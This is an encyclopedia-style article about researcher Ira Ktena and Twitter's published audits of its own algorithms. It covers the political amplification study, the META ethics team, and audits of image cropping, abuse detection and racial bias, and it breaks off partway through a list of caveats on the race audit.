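# Ira Ktena and Twitter's audits of its own algorithms

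## Ktena's work at Twitter and the team that published it

Ira Ktena is a machine learning researcher who worked at Twitter (now X) and later at Google DeepMind. She is one of three equal first authors on *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (2021), a study Twitter published about its own ranking algorithm. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues reported that the algorithm gave more reach to the mainstream political right than to the mainstream left in six of the seven countries they studied. The study was an internal audit, in which a company examines a system it has deployed, using data and controls that outsiders lack.

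How much an audit like this can show about a system's effects on society depends partly on who does it and their position in the company. It is roughly right to say that Twitter's ethics team published the study, but misleading to say that Twitter set up the team and the team then investigated the algorithm.

### The Home timeline

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each user, usually by predicting what that user will engage with. For its first ten years, Twitter's main feed, the Home timeline, showed users tweets and retweets from the accounts they followed, newest first, without using a recommender system.

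That began to change in February 2016, when Twitter's software started picking out tweets that a user would probably want to see and putting them at the top of the feed. Fortune (2016) reported that the selected tweets were still ordered newest first and that users had to opt in, though Twitter planned to switch the feature on for everyone within weeks and let them opt out. Some organisations that relied on the old order objected. Transport for London, which had been posting live service updates, announced that it would send fewer minor alerts because followers would now see some tweets out of sequence. The episode illustrates a difficulty in studying ranked feeds. Ranking affects what people post as well as what they see, and a change in what people post reaches all users, including those whose own feed isn't ranked.

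Twitter's early feed models combined logistic regression (a method that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability) with shallow decision trees and feature combinations that engineers wrote by hand. Twitter's engineers explained on the blog of Google's machine learning library, TensorFlow (2019), that this approach stopped scaling as they added hundreds and then thousands of features. They moved the timeline models to deep learning in 2017.

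In a supplement to the preprint of the amplification study, Huszár and colleagues described how the ranked timeline worked by 2020. The system starts from tweets and retweets by accounts the user follows and adds some from outside that network, commonly tweets that someone the user follows has liked. Neural networks then estimate how likely the user is to like, retweet or reply to each tweet. The inputs fall into four groups:

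- the content of the tweet, such as its inferred topic or whether it contains an image
- the reader's engagement history and the accounts the reader follows
- how people have engaged with the author's past tweets
- how often this reader has engaged with this author before

Other models and hand-written rules also affect the final order. None of the listed inputs is a political label, so if the ranking favours one party, it probably does so through something else, such as how people respond to that party's tweets.

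Users of the iPhone and Android apps could choose to see the latest tweets first, but the app went back to the ranked order after a period of inactivity. Twitter had also kept a small random share of accounts off the ranked timeline since 2016, and Ktena and her co-authors used this group as a baseline for studying the ranking.

### From medical imaging to personalisation

Before working on recommender systems, Ktena took a doctorate in medical image computing at Imperial College London, where she developed methods for analysing brain scans as graphs (networks of points and links). According to *Ira Ktena*, a speaker profile from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, she then became a senior machine learning researcher at Twitter UK. There she worked with the Cortex Applied Research team on real-time personalisation and researched recommender systems and algorithmic transparency. At Google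 DeepMind, where she rose to staff research scientist, her subjects included the reliability of machine learning and models for healthcare and cell biology. She is now at the Ellison Institute of Technology in Oxford, whose staff profile, *Dr Ira Ktena*, lists health and medical science as her main field.

Cortex was Twitter's machine learning organisation. It grew out of Madbits, a start-up that Twitter bought in 2014 for its deep learning expertise. From mid-2016 its main job was to build tools that engineers across the company could use to train and run models. Twitter named Timelines Quality, the group responsible for showing users the most relevant tweets, as one of the internal customers for those tools. Ktena worked on personalisation at Cortex, so she was well placed to understand the Home timeline's ranking system but was not independent of it.

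Before the amplification study came out, Ktena had helped give other researchers access to data from Twitter's Home timeline. She is the second of sixteen authors on *Privacy-Aware Recommender Systems Challenge on Twitter's Home Timeline* (Belli, Ktena and colleagues, 2020), which describes a dataset that Twitter released for the 2020 RecSys Challenge, a competition run with the main academic conference on recommender systems. The team sampled about 160 million possible engagements from the timeline over one week, and users had engaged with the tweet in almost half of them. Another 40 million from the following week were used for validation and testing.

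Entrants had to predict whether a given user would like, reply to, retweet or quote a given tweet. The paper frames this as a ranking problem. The task is to learn a scoring function $f$ such that $f(u,i) > f(u,i')$ in as many cases as possible where user $u$ prefers tweet $i$ to tweet $i'$. The feed can then show tweets in order of score.

Because of privacy rules, the release contained only public tweets, with hashed user identifiers. When a user deleted a tweet, the organisers removed it from the dataset shortly afterwards. The training data therefore shrank over time, which protects users but makes it harder to repeat an earlier result exactly.

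Twitter cannot observe whether a user values a tweet, so Belli and colleagues used engagement as a stand-in for quality, and they acknowledged that the two can differ. For example, a user who answers a very polarised tweet with an inflammatory reply raises the engagement figure but has probably got nothing good out of the recommendation. Ktena and her colleagues had therefore published, before the political study appeared, one reason why a feed built on predicted engagement might serve people badly. Outsiders could use the dataset to build their own ranking model, but it could not show whether Twitter's ranking served people badly in politics, because it included no group of users with chronological feeds for comparison.

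### Her part in the amplification study

PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, prints a statement of each author's contributions to a paper. On this one, Ferenc Huszár, Ktena and Conor O'Brien contributed equally. Ktena helped to design the research, perform it, analyse the data and write the paper, and Huszár is the only other author credited with all four. O'Brien performed research, analysed data and curated the datasets. Andrew Schlaikjer worked on the design and the analysis. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, helped to design the research, perform it and write the paper. Luca Belli took part in the research and coordinated Twitter's internal review of the paper.

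Twitter had paid all six authors, Hardt as a consultant and the others as employees. O'Brien, Belli and Schlaikjer also declared a financial interest in the company, but Ktena did not.

Sources differ on which Twitter team Ktena belonged to. In PNAS, she and all her coauthors except Hardt gave a single Twitter address, that of the Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team, or META (unrelated to Meta, the company that owns Facebook). In the October 2021 preprint, Huszár and colleagues had written only "Twitter". Ktena's biographies name Cortex and don't mention META. A footnote in PNAS gives DeepMind as her present address, and Twitter also listed her as "now at DeepMind Technologies" in its October 2021 announcement.

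The PNAS byline is best read as crediting the team that published the study. It can't be a list of META's staff in December 2021, because Huszár, who appears under the same address, had left his full-time job at Twitter in July 2020 and stayed on only as a part-time consultant. Ktena had probably left Twitter in 2020 too, since that year's dataset paper already lists her at DeepMind and notes that she did the work while at Twitter. Whether she ever formally belonged to META is unclear, but the team's early history suggests that formal membership may not have meant much at the time.

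### How META formed

In 2019 Twitter announced a partnership with Berkeley to study machine learning in social systems. Hardt and his colleague Ben Recht were to lead it, working with a team inside Twitter. The announcement focused on feedback loops, in which people change their behaviour in response to an algorithm's recommendations and the algorithm adapts to the new behaviour, a cycle that can reinforce itself. Hardt's involvement in the amplification study two years later fits this arrangement.

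META existed by the middle of that year. In TWIML's podcast episode *Productizing ML at Scale at Twitter with Yi Zhuang* (3 June 2019), a technical lead from Cortex discussed a "newly assembled" team called Meta that was to explore bias, fairness and accountability in Twitter's models. When Twitter bought the London start-up Fabula AI, also in 2019, it said it was building a research group whose subjects would include machine learning ethics and recommendation systems.

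Huszár connects the two teams. According to his profile at the University of Cambridge, which he joined in 2020, he helped set up META. According to a second profile, Digital Harbor's *Ferenc Huszár*, he worked on ethics and transparency in Cortex Applied Research, the team that Ktena worked with. Most likely, META began in or next to Cortex and drew on people who were already building and studying recommender systems there. If so, it would not have been unusual for a Cortex researcher to work on a META project.

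The public came to know META largely as Rumman Chowdhury's team. She had led responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture and left in November 2020 to found Parity AI, a start-up that helped companies audit their models. Twitter hired her and her team about two months later. The Next Web's *Twitter will reveal how its algorithmic biases cause ‘unintended harms’* (2021) dates her appointment as META's director to February 2021. Jutta Williams, who had worked at Google and Facebook, led product, and Belli was a leading figure in the team's research.

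In a June 2021 interview with Tech Brew, *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment*, Chowdhury described her goals for the job. She argued that academics could publish papers too, so a team inside the company had a duty to change the product. She was drawing up a questionnaire for the owners of Twitter's models, whose answers would be used to rate each model as high, medium or low risk. META would then work with the model's engineers to test it for the problems raised in the answers. She also wanted engineers across Twitter to have the training and tools to check their own models, so that META would not be the only team looking for bias. Her long-term aim was to find harms before users did, but she conceded that the field lacked good standards and was still mostly responding to harms after they occurred.

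### The initiative of April 2021

On 14 April 2021 Chowdhury and Williams announced Responsible Machine Learning, a company-wide programme with META at its head. Digital Watch's *Twitter starts new initiative to analyse harmful impact of algorithms* gives its four principles as responsibility for algorithmic decisions, fair outcomes, transparency about decisions and how Twitter reached them, and more choice for users over the algorithms. The concrete part was a promise to publish three analyses in the coming months, which Rappler listed:

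- a gender and racial bias analysis of the algorithm that cropped images
- a fairness assessment of Home timeline recommendations across racial subgroups
- a comparison, covering seven countries, of how Twitter's recommendations varied with political ideology

Twitter said it might remove an algorithm or write new standards in response to the results, but that the work would "not always translate into visible product changes". It also promised to report some of its unsuccessful attempts, which companies rarely do. The Next Web noted that critics often accuse technology firms of using such programmes to deflect criticism and regulation, but that AI ethicists had praised this one. They included Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, whom Google had fired two months earlier.

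The third analysis on the list was the study that Ktena had worked on. PNAS had received the manuscript on 11 December 2020, four months before the announcement and about two months before Chowdhury's appointment, and the tweets it analysed dated from the spring and summer of that year. So neither Responsible Machine Learning nor Chowdhury commissioned the study, though the authors thank her, among others, for feedback and support. Work on the paper continued after the announcement. Its reference list gives 15 May 2021 as the date the authors consulted an expert survey of party positions, and PNAS accepted the paper on 5 October. Twitter announced the results that month, and the journal published them on 21 December.

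The study is weak evidence that an ethics programme like Twitter's in 2021 leads a company to ask awkward questions about itself, because researchers close to the ranking system had asked this one earlier, using an experiment that Twitter was already running. The new programme may have mattered more to the study's publication. A company's management can block an unflattering result, but by the time this one was ready, Twitter had publicly promised in April to release it. *How Twitter got research right*, a Platformer newsletter article of November 2021, pointed out how easily an executive or a board member could have argued against publishing. Nothing on record shows whether the promise was decisive.

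Chowdhury and Belli wrote the blog post that presented the study to the public, and Chowdhury and Williams explained it to Platformer. Ktena, by then at DeepMind, seems not to have commented publicly on the results or on the end of META in November 2022, when members of the team announced on Twitter that they had lost their jobs, according to Gizmodo. Her biographies mention only that The Economist and the BBC featured her research.

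## The study of political amplification

The accounts that Twitter had kept off the ranked timeline were part of a holdback experiment, in which a company withholds a new feature from some users to measure the feature's effects.

### The holdback experiment

The experiment began in June 2016. Twitter assigned existing accounts to groups at random and new accounts when users created them, and each account stayed in its group. The control group, 1% of all accounts, kept the chronological feed. The treatment group, another 4%, had the same ranked timeline as most users. Huszár and colleagues counted 11.6 million control accounts and 46.5 million treatment accounts on 5 June 2020. Many were dormant, and only about 7 million logged in on a typical day.

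Twitter still used algorithms to personalise control users' search results, trends, notifications and suggestions of accounts to follow. Treatment users who set their app to show the latest tweets first still counted as treatment users, which would tend to shrink any difference between the groups.

Twitter had created the control group to monitor and improve its ranking, so it treated the study as ordinary business. The company's legal and privacy teams reviewed the study, but it did not go before an institutional review board, the kind of ethics committee that vets university research on people. The teams decided that Twitter did not need to give users further notice or ask for their consent.

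In the supplement to their preprint, Huszár and colleagues also describe the rest of the company's influence on the study. They conceived it in November 2019, and Cortex Applied Research gave it staff time after a review of projects that December. They wrote down their hypotheses in advance but did not publish them, so outsiders can't check the results against the original plan. After the public policy team objected to the study's focus on the United States and the United Kingdom, the researchers added more countries. They also licensed a second source of media-bias ratings because several teams distrusted a single one. The policy, investor relations, legal and communications teams all had to approve the paper before submission, and the authors say none of them asked for changes.

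### The amplification ratio

Twitter's software recorded a "linger impression" whenever at least half of a tweet's area stayed on screen for at least half a second. Engineers had built this definition into the apps, so the researchers could not try a different one. A linger impression is a better sign of attention than a loaded tweet, since a user who scrolls quickly past a hundred tweets may register few or none, but it doesn't show that the user read the tweet.

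The reach of a set of tweets is the number of different users who had a linger impression of at least one of them on a given day. Someone who sees ten tweets from the same party counts once. The amplification ratio compares reach in the two groups. In words, divide the number of treatment users reached by four times the number of control users reached, then subtract one. Huszár and colleagues write it as

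$$a_d(T) = \left(\frac{|U_{T,d} \cap U_{\text{treatment}}| + 1}{4\,|U_{T,d} \cap U_{\text{control}}| + 1} - 1\right) \times 100\%$$

where $T$ is the set of tweets, $U_{T,d}$ is the set of users who saw at least one of them on day $d$, and the vertical bars mean "the number of users in". The 4 is there because the treatment group is four times as large. The added 1s prevent division by zero and make almost no difference for a sizeable audience. At 0%, users in the two groups are equally likely to see the tweets. At 100%, users with the ranked timeline are twice as likely to see them.

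If $T$ contains one politician's tweets, the result is that politician's individual amplification. If it contains all the tweets by a party's members, the result is the party's group amplification.

### Parties and news outlets

The researchers found 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany, and measured their reach from 1 April to 15 August 2020. They chose countries that had enough users in the experiment and reliable lists of politicians' accounts. India, Brazil and Turkey lacked reliable lists. In Turkey, the researchers could identify accounts for only 110 of 600 legislators. They counted views of original tweets, replies and quote tweets, but not plain retweets, and included only views from within the politician's own country.

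All the parties had more reach on the ranked timeline, in some cases over 200% more. The comparison between left and right used the largest mainstream party on each side. The party on the right was amplified significantly more in every country but Germany, where the difference between the Social Democrats and the Christian Democrats was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In the United Kingdom, it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives.

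These two gaps remained when the researchers excluded Justin Trudeau, Boris Johnson and other leading figures on both sides, so heads of government don't explain them. Being in power doesn't explain them either, since the Conservatives governed in Britain and were in opposition in Canada.

In Canada, ranking multiplied the Liberals' daily reach by 1.43 and the Conservatives' by 2.67, but the Conservatives did not necessarily reach more people. A party can have a low ratio because ranking does little for it or because its members already do well on the chronological feed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, note that chronological order favours accounts that post often.

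The researchers also tested the common belief that ranking favours the extremes. In Japan, France, Spain and Germany, they compared far-left and far-right parties, such as Vox and Alternative for Germany, with mainstream parties in the same country. The far-left and far-right parties were generally amplified less. This is decent evidence about parties with seats in parliament, but weak evidence about extreme material from other accounts.

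Legislators write only a small part of the political content on Twitter, so a second analysis covered any user's tweets that linked to a political or general news article from a US outlet. The researchers grouped the outlets by political leaning, using ratings from AllSides and Ad Fontes Media. The AllSides version covered about 100 million tweets linking to 6.3 million articles. The paper's main text, the preprint and Twitter's announcement give the dates of these tweets as 1 April to 15 August 2020. The methods section of the PNAS version gives 1 March to 30 June for a dataset with exactly the same number of tweets, but those dates are probably an error.

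News links gained much less from ranking than politicians did. With the AllSides ratings, partisan outlets gained more than centrist ones, and the partisan right gained slightly more than the partisan left, which gained 12%. With the Ad Fontes ratings, the partisan left had a notably low gain of 10.5%, neutral outlets also gained less than most, and the other categories differed little. The two organisations mostly agree about right-wing outlets, but Ad Fontes tends to place left-leaning ones closer to the centre. For example, it rates New York Times news coverage as neutral, while AllSides rates it as leaning left. The finding about news therefore depends partly on which ratings are used, and it is weaker than the finding about parties.

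### Why party did not predict a politician's amplification

Ranking raised the reach of some individual politicians by up to 400% and reduced the reach of others. Huszár and colleagues compared politicians in the main left-wing and right-wing parties and found no significant link between party and individual amplification. This finding and the party results can both be true because a party's reach is not the sum of its members' reach.

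In an invented example that ignores the formula's added 1s, two parties have two politicians each, and every politician reaches 100 control users and 800 treatment users. Each politician's amplification is then $800/(4 \times 100) - 1$, or 100%. The parties differ only in how much their politicians' audiences overlap. Party A's two politicians reach the same 800 treatment users but separate sets of control users. Party B's politicians share no audience.

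| | Treatment users reached | Control users reached | Group amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 800 | 200 | 0% |
| Party B | 1,600 | 200 | 100% |

All four politicians have the same individual amplification, yet the ranked timeline doubles one party's reach and adds nothing to the other's. A party's group amplification can also be higher than that of any member. If a party's politicians all reached the same 100 people in the control group but had audiences that didn't overlap in the treatment group, its group amplification would be 300%.

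The right's advantage may therefore come partly from overlap, if ranking spread right-wing politicians' tweets across a wider range of people without giving the typical right-wing politician a larger boost. It may also arise because politicians with large audiences weigh heavily in a party's total, while the individual comparison counts every politician equally. The researchers reduced this effect by recalculating the party figures on many random samples of members and days. Party may also matter for individuals, but the test could have missed it because politicians vary so much and some parties are small.

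Rumman Chowdhury, META's director, gave a different reason in her public summary, reproduced in BetaNews' *Twitter's algorithms actually promote right-wing ideologies, not liberal ones* (2021). She wrote that party affiliation "is not a factor our systems consider", so two members of a party would not necessarily get the same amplification. That may explain why amplification varies within a party, but not how two parties can differ in amplification when their members, on average, do not.

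### Interference and a changing algorithm

The groups in a randomised experiment differ only in the treatment, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to it, provided that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else. This condition fails on Twitter. When a user in the treatment group retweets a politician's tweet that the ranking showed them, a control user who follows them sees it too. Statisticians call this interference, and because of it Huszár and colleagues say that their figures are not unbiased estimates of the ranking's causal effect.

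Ktena and colleagues expect the true effect to be larger, because interference makes the two groups more alike. In the invented example, suppose that retweets by treatment users bring one politician's tweets to 50 more control users, for a total of 150. The measured amplification falls from 100% to 33%. The same arithmetic shows that interference can distort the gap between parties in either direction. If one party's supporters retweet much more than the other's, the measured figures would differ even if ranking helped both parties equally. The expectation is reasonable for the effect of ranking as a whole, but it gives less assurance about the difference between left and right.

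The algorithm also changed while the experiment ran. Twitter had used differences between the two groups to improve the ranking, so the treatment depended partly on earlier results from the same experiment. The percentages describe the ranking in spring and summer 2020 and may not have held a year later.

The experiment does not show what would happen if Twitter gave everyone a chronological feed, as Eckles (2021) pointed out in *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking*, his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. Eckles, who studies experiments in networks at MIT and disclosed that he was a consultant to Twitter, saw the experiment's length as an advantage because control users had had time to adjust whom they followed. But politicians had not adjusted to a chronological Twitter. He argued that they and their staff had tuned their tweets to the ranked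 timeline that most of their audience used, and would change what they posted and when if Twitter removed it. He would not have been surprised if some key results disappeared or reversed once politicians had adapted.

The study also measured exposure, not opinions. A higher ratio means that more people had a party's tweets on their screens, including people who disliked what they saw. Outside researchers tested whether the ranking changes people's political views in a 2023 experiment.

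### The chronological baseline

Amplification is measured against a baseline. In *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023), Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich, who had both published research with members of META, argue that a chronological feed is not a neutral baseline. Their objection is that it shows tweets from the accounts a user follows, and the platform has helped to determine which accounts those are. If its search or account suggestions favoured certain people in the past, those people now have more followers and will do well on the chronological feed too. Using that feed as the baseline therefore removes part of the bias one is trying to measure.

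Lum and Lazovich illustrate this with a simulation of 100 accounts whose interests are, on average, identical. The ranking gives some accounts an undeserved boost, and users have a 5% chance of following each account they see. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich compare the ranked feed with a chronological one. If the boost has stayed constant, they measure no amplification, however large the boost, because the follow network already reflects it. If the earlier rounds were unbiased, they find with the same method that the largest boosts give the favoured accounts about four times as many views.

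The simulation probably overstates the problem for Twitter's experiment. Its chronological feed draws on a network that the biased ranking built, whereas Twitter's control users had never had a ranked Home timeline. They did see Twitter's account suggestions, trends and search results, as well as retweets by people with ranked feeds, so some past bias could still have affected whom they followed. Lum and Lazovich call Twitter's study the best example to date of measuring amplification on a real platform.

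The best reply to the objection is to stop looking for a neutral baseline. In *Making Amplification Measurable* (2023), Stray, Thorburn and Bengani argue that no baseline is correct, because nobody can say how many people ought to see a given tweet. They recommend that researchers name the baseline they use and, ideally, compare several algorithms, and they cite Twitter's long-term control group as a helpful though imperfect tool for this. On this view, the study measures only how the reach of parties differed between Twitter's ranked and chronological feeds when nearly everyone else was using the ranked one. It can't show that either feed gave a party its fair share.

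### The algorithm or its users

When it announced the results, Twitter said that all algorithms amplify, and that this becomes a problem if preferential treatment results from how the algorithm is built rather than how people interact with it. The company said the study had identified what was happening, but that finding out why was much harder and would need further work.

One possible explanation is user behavior. Researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics suggested in *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (The Washington Post, 2021) that conservative politicians are more often "ratioed", meaning their tweets get far more replies than likes, usually hostile ones. Since hostile replies also count as engagement, the ranking may show such tweets to more people.

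Even if this is right, it doesn't rule out the algorithm as a cause. Eckles says platforms typically rank a feed by predicting the probability of each action a user might take, multiplying each probability by a weight and adding up the results.

$$\text{score} = w_{\text{like}}\,P(\text{like}) + w_{\text{reply}}\,P(\text{reply}) + \dots$$

Users' behaviour determines the probabilities, but the company chooses the weights. Suppose one tweet has a 2% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, and another has a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. With equal weights, they tie. If replies count double, the first tweet wins by 10 points to 7. If likes count double, the second wins by 11 to 8. If most tweets of the first kind come from one party, the choice of weights will affect that party's reach, even though the system has no information about parties and users' behaviour does not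 change.

Jutta Williams, META's product lead, told Platformer that the weighting might be part of the cause but that nobody had intended an effect on political affiliation. The design could still have produced a bias without anyone intending it.

The training data also make it hard to separate the algorithm's effect from users' behaviour. Huszár and colleagues explain that Twitter trained its ranking models on engagement by treatment users and most users outside the experiment, but not by the control group. The models therefore learned mainly from people's reactions to tweets that earlier versions of the ranking had selected. Stray and colleagues would isolate the algorithm's contribution by comparing two algorithms while holding user behaviour constant, but acknowledge that this is difficult because a new algorithm changes what people post and how they respond. The holdback experiment compares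 the two feeds after years of such changes.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that the overall result may hide a simpler pattern. They simulated a Twitter-like feed for 6,363 politically engaged French accounts, using models trained on volunteers' data to predict likes and retweets. Across all users, ranking favoured the right, as in Twitter's study. When they divided users by political leaning, however, ranking mostly gave people more of what they already agreed with. Far-left users saw 42% more tweets from Communist members of parliament than on a chronological feed and 31% fewer from the centrist governing party. But they also saw more from some far-right politicians, who shared their hostility to elites.

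The simulation also showed that a measure of reach, which counts each user only once, can fall even when exposure rises. Under ranking, the number of far-left users who saw at least one tweet from the left-wing party La France Insoumise fell by about 10%, but the number of times far-left users saw the party's tweets rose by 34%.

This is a plausible explanation of how an engagement-based feed could favour one side overall without favouring it for every user. It isn't a test of Twitter's own ranking, which used more signals and included tweets from accounts that users did not follow. Huszár and colleagues could have checked this explanation by splitting their audience by political leaning, but they reported results only for each country as a whole.

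Even a complete account of users' behaviour would not show whether they wanted the tweets they got. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out that a chronological baseline accounts for whom users chose to follow but can't separate their considered preferences from impulses that the algorithm exploits. They therefore asked 806 Twitter users in February 2023 about individual tweets from both the chronological and the algorithmic feeds. The users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had picked for them.

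## META's audits of image cropping, abuse detection and race

META also published audits of the software that cropped photos, of a model that flagged abusive tweets, and of how the Home timeline treated tweets by people of different races. Twitter had promised the audits of cropping and race in April 2021. Ktena is not an author of any of the three papers and is not known to have worked on them. Two of her co-authors on the political study, Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt, helped write the paper on race.

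### How Twitter cropped photos

From January 2018, Twitter used a machine learning model to decide which part of a photo to show in the feed. The model was trained on eye-tracking data to predict saliency, meaning how much people tend to look at each part of a picture. It scored each point on a grid, and the software cropped the photo around the highest-scoring point. If the left and right sides had nearly the same scores, the software kept the centre instead.

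Users noticed problems before META did. According to *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021), some investigated gender bias in the crops in January 2019 but got little attention. The wider controversy began in September 2020, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), when Colin Madland, a White PhD student, tweeted that the crop favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Other users posted their own tests, but a few striking photos can't show how often a model favours one group.

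To test whether the cropping model favoured any group, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, used photos of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that lists many people's gender and ethnic group. Their four groups ranged in size from 213 White women to 1,348 Black men. They drew one photo at random from each of two groups, joined them side by side and recorded which one contained the point the model scored highest. They did this 10,000 times for each pair of groups. A model with no preference would choose each group half the time.

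The model chose women over men in about 58% of pairs and White people over Black people in about 54%. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives these as differences of 8% and 4% from parity. The model chose White women over Black women 57% of the time, White men over Black men 52% of the time, and White women over Black men 63.5% of the time. The paper's margin of error is one percentage point, but it covers only variation from the random pairing of photos. Each White woman's photo appeared about 47 times in every comparison, so a different set of 213 photos might have given a noticeably different result.

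The racial gap also depended on joining the photos. When Yee and colleagues scored each photo separately and compared the scores, the model still favoured women, but it favoured Black men over White men, and White women's advantage over Black women shrank. Contrast may explain the gap, since most of the photos had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. The model had favoured Black people in a Twitter user's informal test with faces on a white background. Yee and colleagues call this explanation speculative and say it would not excuse the disparity.

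They did not study whether the eye-tracking data contributed, and it isn't clear exactly what those data were. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, an outside audit, points out that Twitter's paper lists three public datasets, while a company blog post also mentions other third-party data.

Users had also complained that the software cropped photos of women to show their bodies. The team checked 100 photos of men and 100 of women, all with more than one high-scoring area. The crop missed the head in at most three photos in each group. In those photos, the model had picked out something else, such as the number on a sports shirt.

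Yee and colleagues recommended replacing the tool, for reasons that would apply even if it had treated all groups equally. The software always centred the crop on the point with the highest score. If two faces scored 0.71 and 0.70, every user who uploaded that photo would get a crop centred on the first face, so a trivial difference in score would become a large difference in visibility. The model also could not account for what a crop would mean to viewers. Showing only the darker-skinned of two people means one thing if the tweet is about software engineers and another if it is about criminals.

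Twitter had already said in October 2020 that it would rely less on the cropping tool. It began showing some users uncropped photos in March 2021 and extended this to everyone on its phone apps in May, the month it published the audit. The public complaints therefore probably did more to end the cropping than the audit did. The removal was still incomplete in September, when a Twitter spokesperson told Tech Brew that it was "a work in progress", with uncropped photos still to come to the website.

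### The bias bounty

From 30 July to 6 August 2021, META ran a contest for outsiders to find further harms in the cropping model. Technology companies often pay people who report security flaws, and META adapted the idea by offering five prizes of between $500 and $3,500. Twitter announced the winners at DEF CON, a hacking conference. META had to reassure colleagues about trade secrets, which was easier because the cropping code was already public.

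Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student at the Swiss university EPFL, won first prize. According to Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people*, he found that beauty filters could raise a face's saliency score by making it look slimmer, younger or lighter-skinned. Other winners found that the model rarely chose people in wheelchairs, favoured emojis with lighter skin and, in memes, favoured English text over Arabic script. META's audit could not have found most of these biases, because it compared people only by race and gender.

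The contest had limitations too. Entrants earned extra points for harms that could affect more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that this discouraged work on small groups, such as trans people, who sometimes suffer the worst harms. The team also had less than 48 hours to assess about 32 entries.

Chowdhury hoped to turn the contest into a permanent programme, but Twitter (2021) had described it in the rules as a one-off. The contest was also a fairly easy test of the company's openness, since Twitter was already phasing out the model it had asked people to criticise.

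### Tweets wrongly flagged as abusive

Twitter removed tweets that broke its rules on abuse but often left up tweets that came close to breaking them, which it called marginal abuse. A model scored every English tweet from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to contain content such as insults, sexual harassment or dehumanising language. If the score was above a threshold, Twitter did not recommend the tweet to people who didn't follow its author. Twitter also used the scores to rank replies and to decide when to ask users to reconsider a tweet before posting it.

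In 2022 META examined whether the model's mistakes fell on marginalised groups. In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups*, Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2022) used the words in tweets rather than data about authors' identities. They took tweets that human reviewers had labelled and picked out those the model had flagged but the reviewers considered acceptable. They then trained a second, simpler model to predict from a tweet's words whether it was one of these errors.

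They examined the 350 words, out of 6,313, most strongly linked to errors and grouped the patterns by hand. The words included identity terms such as "gay", "muslim" and "black", slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, swear words that people use for emphasis, and words like "racist", which people may use when objecting to abuse.

Twitter's method of collecting training data probably contributed to these errors. Part of the data was a random sample weighted by views, in which about 2% of tweets were abusive. The rest were tweets that the current model rated as probably abusive or that users were likely to report, and about 30% of those were abusive. A harmless tweet containing "queer" was therefore less likely to enter the training data than an abusive one, so the data overstated how often the word was used abusively. The next model could learn this association and help to select another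 skewed sample.

To correct this, Yee and colleagues added about 46,000 randomly chosen tweets containing the words that most concerned them to the original training set of about 515,000. Most of the added tweets were harmless. They then measured, for each of 33 keywords, how reliably the model scored abusive tweets without the keyword higher than acceptable tweets with it. A perfect model would get 1, and guessing would get 0.5.

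| | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best and worst keywords | 0.317 | 0.264 |
| Spread across all keywords (adjusted standard deviation) | 0.063 | 0.062 |
| Overall ability to separate abusive from acceptable tweets | 0.963 | 0.961 |

Yee and colleagues judged the retrained model fairer, with little loss in overall performance, but called the improvement minimal. Results got worse for some keywords, and the team could not find out why. The smaller gap between the best and worst keywords is also weak evidence, because it depends on only two words and is given without a margin of error. Some keywords had little test data, such as "privileged", which had only 55 acceptable tweets. The paper does not say whether Twitter deployed the retrained model.

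The audit also treated the majority judgement of each tweet's five reviewers as correct. If most of them mistook a reclaimed slur for an insult, the audit would count the model's flag as correct too, and so understate the problem.

The 350 words also included "republican", "liberal", "conservative", "communist" and the names of politicians. The team left political bias for future work. This gap matters because the model helped decide which tweets reached people who didn't follow the author. Such a filter could be one reason ranking amplified some parties more than others, but this audit did not test that, and its data came from after the period the political study covered.

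### Race and the Home timeline

META could give the cropping model a pair of photos, or the abuse model a tweet, and check the output. An author's reach on the Home timeline is harder to study because it depends on several models and on what many users do. Ktena and her co-authors on the political study had a control group and public lists of politicians. There is no such list of users' races, which Twitter did not generally collect.

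Belli, Yee and colleagues (2022), in *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline*, therefore used US census data on the racial make-up of counties. They studied tens of millions of users who tweeted between 1 and 9 September 2021, and assigned each to the county where they had logged in most often during two weeks in August. They then counted how many times each user's tweets appeared on ranked timelines, counting repeat views by the same reader once, and adjusted for how much the user tweeted and how many followers they had:

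$$\text{normalised impressions} = \frac{\text{unique impressions}}{(1+\text{tweets})\times(1+\text{followers})}$$

They called a user "amplified" if this figure was above the US median. For each county, they compared the share of amplified users with the share of residents who were Black or White.

When Belli and colleagues gave more weight to counties with more Twitter users, the share of users who were amplified was, on average, about 1.5 points lower in counties with 10 percentage points more White residents. It was about 0.5 points higher in counties with 10 points more Black residents. They describe the second relationship as not significant, but its 95% confidence interval excludes zero, so it is significant by the usual standard. It is very weak, though, as the Black share of the population explains less than 1% of the variation between counties. The White share explains about 10%,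 or about 1% if all counties are weighted equally.

On their face, these results mean that tweets from whiter counties got slightly less exposure. They don't show whether Twitter favoured Black or White authors, because drawing conclusions about authors from county data requires several doubtful steps.

1. People may not live where they log in. Someone with a poor connection at home might use Twitter at work or in a library in another county.
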